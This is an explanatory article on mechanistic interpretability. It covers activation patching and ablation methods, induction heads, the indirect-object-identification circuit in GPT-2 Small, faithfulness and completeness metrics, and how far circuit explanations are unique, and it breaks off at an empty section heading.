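# Causal models of how the components of a neural network route, amplify and regulate information

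## What a causal model of a network's components is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers (its weights) that an automatic training process has set. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what each part of this arithmetic does. In this field, a causal model is a claim that a trained network behaves as it does on some kind of input because certain parts pass information to certain other parts, strengthen it or suppress it. Researchers test such a claim by intervening, which means overwriting the output of one part while the network runs and measuring what changes later in the computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares this procedure to a gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it contributes.

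Correlations inside a network are easy to find but often reveal little about how it works. A small classifier trained on the network's internal activity can recover the length of a sentence or the grammatical role of a word, even though the network may not use either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, does not count such a finding as mechanistic until someone has tested it by intervening on the network. Nearly all work in the field concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, so this section starts with the transformer's parts.

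### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. It starts by looking up a vector for each token: a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one. The layers that follow never replace this vector. Each one adds something to it. The running sum at each token position is the *residual stream*, and every component reads from it and adds its output to it. At the last position, with $x_0$ for the initial vector,

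$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{MLP output}).$$

The model then multiplies $x_{\text{final}}$ by a last matrix, the unembedding, which gives each vocabulary token a score called its *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the initial vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the sum in full. Many of the field's methods work by reading or altering the terms of this sum.

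*Attention heads* move information between positions. At position $i$ a head compares the vector there with the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and writes a weighted mixture into the stream at $i$:

$$\text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

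where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's own small workspace. The part of the comparison that comes from position $i$ goes by the name of the query, and the part that comes from $j$ is the key. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the two matrices do separate jobs. $W_{QK}$ fixes where the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ fixes what it copies and in what form. An experimenter can therefore freeze the attention weights and change only what flows through them, or do the reverse.

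*MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward blocks) work at each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, uses the result to scale a fixed vector, and adds that vector back to the stream. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have been much harder to analyze than heads.

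A head typically works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can write to the stream without interfering. Whatever a component writes stays there until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel information by reading it and writing its negative, which the researchers interpreted as a kind of memory management.

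Layer normalisation complicates this sum slightly. Each component receives a rescaled copy of the stream, and the scale depends on everything in the stream at that point. Researchers usually hold the scale fixed for a given input and treat the rest as linear.

### One pass as a graph without cycles

During a single forward pass, information travels one way. Layer 7 can use what layers 1 to 6 wrote, but nothing it computes can reach layer 6 until the next pass. Similarly, position 20 can use only positions 1 to 20. The components therefore form a directed graph with no cycles, in which each node is one component at one position and each arrow runs from a node to another that reads its output.

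A network's computational graph is a structural causal model in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a set of variables each of which is a function of its parents in the graph. Every function in a network is known exactly, and an experimenter can repeat an intervention on the identical network as often as they want, whereas in medicine or economics the functions are unknown and experiments are expensive. The whole graph is a perfect causal model of the network, but no human can follow it. Researchers therefore look for a small piece of it, a *circuit*, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges carry information between them. They then need to test separately how closely the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network, which is called its faithfulness.

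When a model writes a paragraph, it appends each new token to the text and runs again, so its output becomes part of its next input. Each cycle of this loop takes a full pass through the model. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token but not longer behaviour.

### Ways of intervening

In Pearl's notation, the intervention $\text{do}(c = \tilde h)$ means running the model as usual, except that component $c$ outputs $\tilde h$. The effect of $c$ is the resulting change in the model's output, which depends heavily on $\tilde h$.

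*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. It is simple, but if a head's output is normally far from zero, later layers may receive a stream unlike any in training, and part of the damage comes from that unfamiliar input. *Mean ablation* substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, which removes what is specific to this prompt and keeps what is constant across prompts. *Resample ablation* substitutes the component's output on another prompt, so the replacement is at least a value the component actually produces. Papers also differ in how they switch off a head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) blanks the head's output vector and leaves its attention unchanged, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets the head's attention scores to minus infinity.

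*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of a network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves every activation. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the first run, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring the original answer back. If the third run gives "Paris", the component carried something that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda measure the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", scaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, shows whether the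 answer depended on the component's original value.

Zhang and Nanda's main finding is that results depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Earlier work on factual recall had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the tokens of the subject, and had found a clear peak of importance in the MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped one landmark for another, the peak almost vanished. Across their variations, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. In the smaller GPT-2, noise also made one early head look harmful to a task that it helps with on ordinary prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and measuring differences between logits, partly because measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer, which are the components that studies of suppression look for.

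Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. *Path patching* limits the change to chosen connections. The input to a component B is a sum that includes a term from an earlier component A, so an experimenter can replace that term in B's input and leave it unchanged in the input to every other component. This measures the effect of A along that one route.

*Direct logit attribution* calculates a component's own term in a token's logit by multiplying the component's output vector by the token's unembedding column. It requires no intervention. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers usually compare the logits of two tokens.

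### Direct and total effect

In a network with two components, A and B, suppose A adds 2 to the output. B takes A's value as input and adds −0.5 times that value, which is −1, so the output is 1.

| What the experimenter does | A's term in the output | B's term in the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sets A to zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets A to zero in the output only; B still reads +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
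| Sets A to zero for B only | +2 | 0 | 2 |

Setting A to zero everywhere lowers the output from 1 to 0, so A's *total effect* is 1. Setting it to zero on the direct route alone lowers the output from 1 to −1, so its *direct effect* is 2. Its *indirect effect*, through B, is −1. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total because B is linear. Real components contain nonlinear steps, so their direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total.

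Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reports one can seem to contradict a paper that reports the other. The measured effect also depends on the baseline. If A writes +2 on every prompt, mean ablation replaces 2 with 2, so the measured effect is zero.

Now suppose that B wrote −1 regardless of A. The output would still be 1, and direct logit attribution would still credit B with −1. Only changing A separates the two cases, because a B that responds to A would change along with it. The verbs in claims about circuits can therefore have fairly strict meanings:

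- A component *routes* information if giving it its activation from another prompt makes the receiving components, and the output, shift towards that other prompt, and if cutting the connection to the receivers stops the shift.
- B *amplifies* A if B's output rises and falls with A's and pushes the same way. With plus half in place of minus half, the output would be 3, and A's total effect (3) would exceed its direct effect (2).
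- B *regulates* A's influence if B's response to A changes how much A's signal counts in the end. In the example B offsets half of it: each unit added to A raises the output by only half a unit. A *gate* is a related case, in which a component adds almost nothing to the output itself but changes whether later components act, so that its direct effect is small and its total effect large.

A component that only writes against the favoured answer is a suppressing component. To call it a regulator, one has to vary the signal, ideally across several strengths, and show that the component responds. Even then, B in the example performs feedforward rather than feedback regulation, because no arrow runs back from the output to B or from B to A, so B cannot respond to whether the output was correct.

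### Induction heads, token by token

Elhage and colleagues worked out in nearly full detail a circuit that completes repeated phrases, in a toy transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. If the text is "copper kettle hissed while the copper" and each word is one token, the second "copper" is at position 6, and the natural guess for position 7 is "kettle".

The first layer has a *previous-token head*, which attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 ("kettle"), it reads position 1 and writes a vector into the stream that encodes "the token before this one was *copper*". At position 3 ("hissed"), it writes a vector that encodes "the token before this one was *kettle*".

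The *induction head* is in the second layer. At position 6, its query comes from the current token, "copper". Its keys come from the information that the first head wrote at each position about the previous token. The key at position 2 matches because the token before it is "copper", so the head attends there. Position 1 contains "copper" itself but does not match, because the key depends on what came before. The OV matrix then copies the token at position 2, raising the logit of "kettle". If the text continues with "kettle", the same steps at position 7 make the head attend to position 3 and raise the logit of "hissed". When there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

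One layer could not do this. A head's attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and without the first head, the vector at position 2 contains no information about position 1. Elhage and colleagues use the term *K-composition* for cases where a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. A later head can also compute its queries from that output (Q-composition), which again changes where it attends. In V-composition, the earlier head supplies the content that the later head copies, and the pair acts like one longer-range head.

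The previous-token head contributes almost nothing directly to the logit of "kettle". It affects the logit by influencing where the second head attends. Direct logit attribution would therefore rank it as unimportant, even though removing it would break the circuit.

### The original evidence

Elhage and colleagues first inferred the mechanism from the weights. A matrix that copies should raise a token's logit when given that same token, so it tends to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. In every induction head of their model, the eigenvalues were strongly positive both for the OV circuit and for the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head. They had selected these heads for their unusually large K-composition, but this did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because the size of a composition does not determine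 its sign. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places even though statistics about which word usually follows another are useless there.

A later correction fixed a bug in the group's software that had hidden some of the composition. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, reports a more direct check in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues. His group found similar heads in its own two-layer models and replaced their attention with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the first head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%,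 and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description therefore accounts for almost all of the first head's effect on the loss, but only about two thirds of the induction head's, or three quarters with the longer matches included.

Olsson and colleagues then asked how much these heads matter for *in-context learning*, meaning a model's ability to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured this as the difference in loss (average prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token, and followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction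 heads, had no such jump.

Things that happen together can have a common cause, so the group changed the architecture to test for causation. In the "smeared key" models, each head can blend a position's key with the key of the position before, which builds in what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual.

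The group also ablated heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The ablations were "pattern-preserving", meaning that they removed what a head contributes to later heads' outputs but kept what it contributes to their attention patterns. This isolates an induction head's own copying, but it would also hide most of what a previous-token head does. For most other heads, ablation raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

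Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the large models, which ran up to 13 billion parameters. Their evidence there was correlations and some examples, such as a head that copies random sequences and also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. The rival explanation they found most compelling was that other kinds of composed heads form during the same period of training and contribute more to in-context learning in large models than induction heads do.

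### How much induction heads matter, on later evidence

Later work has found something close to that rival. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs compactly represent the task shown by a prompt's examples, such as "give the opposite". They ablated the top 2% of heads of each kind and measured few-shot accuracy, meaning how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it, on 19 tasks. Heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so when ablating one group they excluded the top heads of the other. With that control, they found that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning.

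This need not contradict the 2022 result, which used a different measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied both measures to the same three models. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the token-loss score. The damage from removing induction heads also kept growing further into the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Models that gained layers during training, or that run the same layers repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than the standard model did.

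Induction heads seem nearly indispensable for tasks that amount to picking up token patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all of them while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

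Removing a single head is a much weaker test, and the results are correspondingly mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the top induction head in each of eight small open models, all of which have heads with near-perfect induction scores. In three of the models, this reduced copying clearly more than zeroing random heads did; in the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP block in the same layer reduced copying as much or more (2.16 against 1.41 on the paper's score for the smallest Pythia model). This shows that attention heads cannot be the whole mechanism in a model that has MLP blocks, which the 2021 toy model did not. It doesn't show that the MLP does the copying, because deleting a whole MLP block is a much larger change than deleting one head.

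Weak single-head results could also mean that other heads do the same job, or that later components compensate for the missing one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives evidence that heads share work. The paper groups heads into communities using the weights alone, then measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads removed 60.8% of that gain. Ablating the whole community around them removed virtually all of it, even though ablating any one of its other members had almost no effect. A search that scores heads one by one would have missed those members. The result held in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, however, the community can include more than half of the heads in a layer, so the paper has to compare it with control groups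 matched for size and layer to show that the choice of heads matters.

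## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 Small

The natural continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". An induction head at the final "to" would instead find the earlier "to" and raise the logit of "the", the word that followed it. To produce "Mary", a model has to detect that "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small performs it, and other researchers have since used the circuit to test new methods and objections.

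GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in single-token first names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts a prompt as a failure when any other word ranks first. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

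### One sentence, head by head

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure to 26 heads in seven classes. Each head's label gives its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
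| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "the token before this one was *John*" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the earlier "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | the name and the position to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", raising its logit |
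| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | the names | the reverse, lowering the logit of a name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | little, until someone ablates the name movers |

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its location into the residual stream. Induction heads at the second "John" provide the same information by a second route. A previous-token head has marked "went" as the token that follows "John", and the induction heads match that mark and attend to "went". In the previous section's toy model, an induction head would copy "went" into the prediction, but here later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

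The pointer is still at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend from "to" to the second "John" and copy the pointer across. One or more layers later, the name movers compute their queries from the stream at "to", which now includes what the S-inhibition heads wrote. This makes the queries a poor match for the keys at both mentions of "John", which leaves more attention for "Mary". The name movers copy what they attend to, and on average they give the right name 59% of their attention. S-inhibition heads are a clear example of a gate because they change the answer mainly by changing where other heads attend.

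Wang and colleagues also asked what the S-inhibition heads write. It could be the name to avoid ("John"), the place to avoid (the fourth word), or both. To separate the two, they ran the model on altered sentences, saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and patched them into runs on the original sentences. If the first clause becomes "When John and Mary went to the store", the name to avoid is still "John", but the pointer now leads to the slot that "Mary" occupies in the original. With that output patched in, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When they kept the positions and replaced the names with random ones, it fell only to 2.45. Reversing both signals gave −3.16, almost a mirror image of the normal result. Over six such combinations, the logit difference was roughly

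$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. It seems to be relative position, because outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts both mentions of "John" equally, left the result unchanged.

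### Working backwards from the logits

The group found the heads in the opposite order, starting from the output. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver and leaves its other routes alone. For each sentence they prepared a corrupted version with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no name is the correct answer. They took one head's activation from the corrupted run, held every other head at its original value, recomputed the MLP blocks in between, and recorded what reached the receiver. Finally, they ran the model again with that altered input to the receiver and measured how much the logit difference changed.

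The first receiver was the final state of the residual stream. Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To check that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names in general, the group multiplied the residual stream at name positions by each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

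Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They skipped the values because they had just shown that the name movers copy, and they skipped the keys because, they argued, "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Four heads had a clear effect on the queries. Patching the routes from all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so the group called these four the S-inhibition heads.

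The group traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to four heads acting at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the other two, the induction heads, attend to the word after it, "went". When the group replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these early heads supply the position, and the name must reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, perhaps directly from the residual stream at the second "John". The group then traced the induction heads' keys at "went" back to the two previous-token heads.

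Three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act on the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the position signal, but did not test this.

The account has other gaps, most of which the paper lists. For lack of time, the group did not check the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads as Elhage and colleagues had done in the toy model. They also left every MLP block running. Ablating the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together brings it to −1.1, even though ablating most of them individually has little effect. The explanation based on the 26 heads covers how information moves between words, but it relies on MLP blocks whose contribution nobody had analysed.

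Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit therefore includes eight backup name movers. The result also showed that a single ablation could not establish a component's importance.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues needed a way to run it alone. They applied mean ablation to every head outside the circuit, averaging over sentences from the same template with three random names. Such an average keeps the fact that a name belongs in a certain slot, but not which name it is or whether one repeats. They treated heads inside the circuit the same way at positions where the circuit gives them no role. With $f(C(X);X)$ for the logit difference that circuit $C$ produces on sentence $X$, the average score is

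$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[f(C(X);X)\right],$$

and $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the full model.

On this measure, *faithfulness* requires the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, to be small. The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two separate sub-circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, and a researcher who found only one would have no reason to look for the other. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

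$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With one of two redundant sub-circuits, removing all of it leaves the "circuit" empty while the model continues to work, so the gap is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. The gaps were small when the group removed random subsets or one class of heads at a time. They then searched greedily for the worst subset, adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal score. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the group's strictest test. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes (one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head), and the group could not say what the circuit was missing in those cases.

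*Minimality* guards against passengers. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, with $K$ already gone, removing $v$ makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing 8.10 lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.24. The weakest cases are backup name movers such as 9.0, which takes it from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's score, once the group has removed all name movers and negative heads. Every head passed at that level. But this is a lenient standard, since the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head.

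Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But it did worse on completeness when they removed whole classes of heads, because the model has backups that the smaller circuit lacks. The greedy search, however, found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

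The group also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating the right name should cause errors. They added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the opening clause, so that both names occur twice. With this addition, GPT-2 Small scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself disrupt the model. The prediction succeeded, but, as the group concedes, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads behave on them in ways that the original analysis does not cover.

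### How much of the 87% comes from the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the faithfulness test with small changes. They identified six choices in any such test, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier circuit papers they compared had made the same six choices.

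The largest issue is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating the heads outside it, so the heads inside could still pass information along connections that the hypothesis does not include. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, and the score rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, which specifies connections at particular token positions, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit alone then separates the two names by more than the whole model does, so the parts left out have a net effect against the right answer.

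Replacing a head's output with its value on another sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with an average, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Averaging over more sentences raised it, as did restricting the test to sentences in which the repeated name comes first, so the circuit does less well on sentences ordered like the Mary and John example.

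The percentage recovered also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives a recovery of exactly 100%, while computing a percentage for each sentence (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure on their data too. The percentages for individual sentences vary widely. The middle half spans up to 50 points, and a few outliers are in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while overshooting on some sentences and failing on others.

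Some of this variation arises because different kinds of ablation test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with its value on another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the program. An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that substitute values from other inputs, but graded them against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. All three scored perfectly against a reference circuit based on the kind of ablation they used. For IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation would have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at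 all, while one tested with mean ablation needs only the part that chooses between names.

This defence applies to the choice of replacement value, but not to the order of averaging or the number of sentences averaged, which are unrelated to what the circuit is supposed to explain. The 87% is best read as the result of one particular test, and comparing it with a percentage from another paper means little unless both used the same procedure.

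### The same heads on a different task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the same classes of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. This suggests that the circuit is not just an artefact of 15 sentence templates, but some details differed. GPT-2 Medium has one active negative head (19.1), which attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Path patching showed that this head was the most important one.

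The next task used different grammar. The prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects ("a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter") and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Tracing back from the mover heads with path patching again led to duplicate-token and induction heads. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were common to both tasks.

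The main difference was in the middle of the circuit, where the model used "content gatherer" heads on the colour task. These heads attend to the question and direct the movers towards an answer instead of away from one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked them from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance among three colours. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so had no useful effect.

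The researchers therefore forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and let everything after them run normally. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell, and their direct contribution to the logits roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

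This is good evidence that the link from inhibition heads to movers works the same way on unfamiliar input. A model could not apply this repair itself, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong before they could aim the heads. The 78% overlap also depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important (here the top 2% for each task), and Merullo and colleagues say that they have no exact way to measure the overlap. They had picked the two tasks because both seemed to involve copying from a list. Another known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes the end year of an event so that it falls after a given start year, shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

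### When many circuits fit

Wang and colleagues had two IOI circuits that were about equally faithful, although researchers often talk about "the" IOI circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many circuits can pass the usual tests in networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

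They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

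The first of these searches uses only a version of the faithfulness test. A completeness test would probably reject many of the 85 circuits, since a circuit that omits a redundant part diverges from the network once everything except that part is removed. But this would not solve the whole problem, because the second search already requires agreement under intervention and still finds incompatible algorithms. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations as long as each one predicts and controls the network. They also point out that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale has to show why it would.

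In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in real language models, the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, much as an induction head does. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

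Functional tests did not support the idea that the model processes rare words by a separate mechanism, although circuits from rare tokens were larger than those from common tokens and looked different. Connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others, and a core common to most kinds recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between rare and common tokens. Repeated searches on the same kind of token produced different circuits too, so much of the apparent specialisation was noise from the search.

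To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that use different components, and the same procedure distinguished the two rules. It could still have missed very small effects, and specialisation at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

This softens the conclusion one would draw from the XOR networks. The circuits differ as lists of connections, but they look like partial samples of one redundant mechanism rather than rival theories. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports a similar case in GPT-2 Small on a different grammatical task. Khadka ranked the model's roughly 32,000 connections by estimated importance and kept the top 3,000. From these, a trained pruning program returned a circuit of 628 connections, and after further training it returned one of 390. Khadka scores faithfulness as $1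 - KL/KL_{\text{cut}}$, where $KL$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance with every connection cut. The two circuits scored 0.997 and 0.995. Random circuits of the same size as the first scored about zero, so not every circuit of that size is faithful.

The order of operations in the IOI circuit is better established than which heads belong to it. The same steps of detecting a repeat, redirecting attention and copying appear in GPT-2 Medium, but the exact set of heads depends on the thresholds and tests used. Even the order of operations may vary with the prompt's wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite one study in which the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, and another in which circuits traced for single IOI prompts fall into several families.

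In the same paper, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the ones that ACDC had selected. In the IOI test, however, this looser method had given the lower score. The extra connections can evidently raise or lower the score, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that they always raise it.

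### Benchmarks, proofs and sparser models

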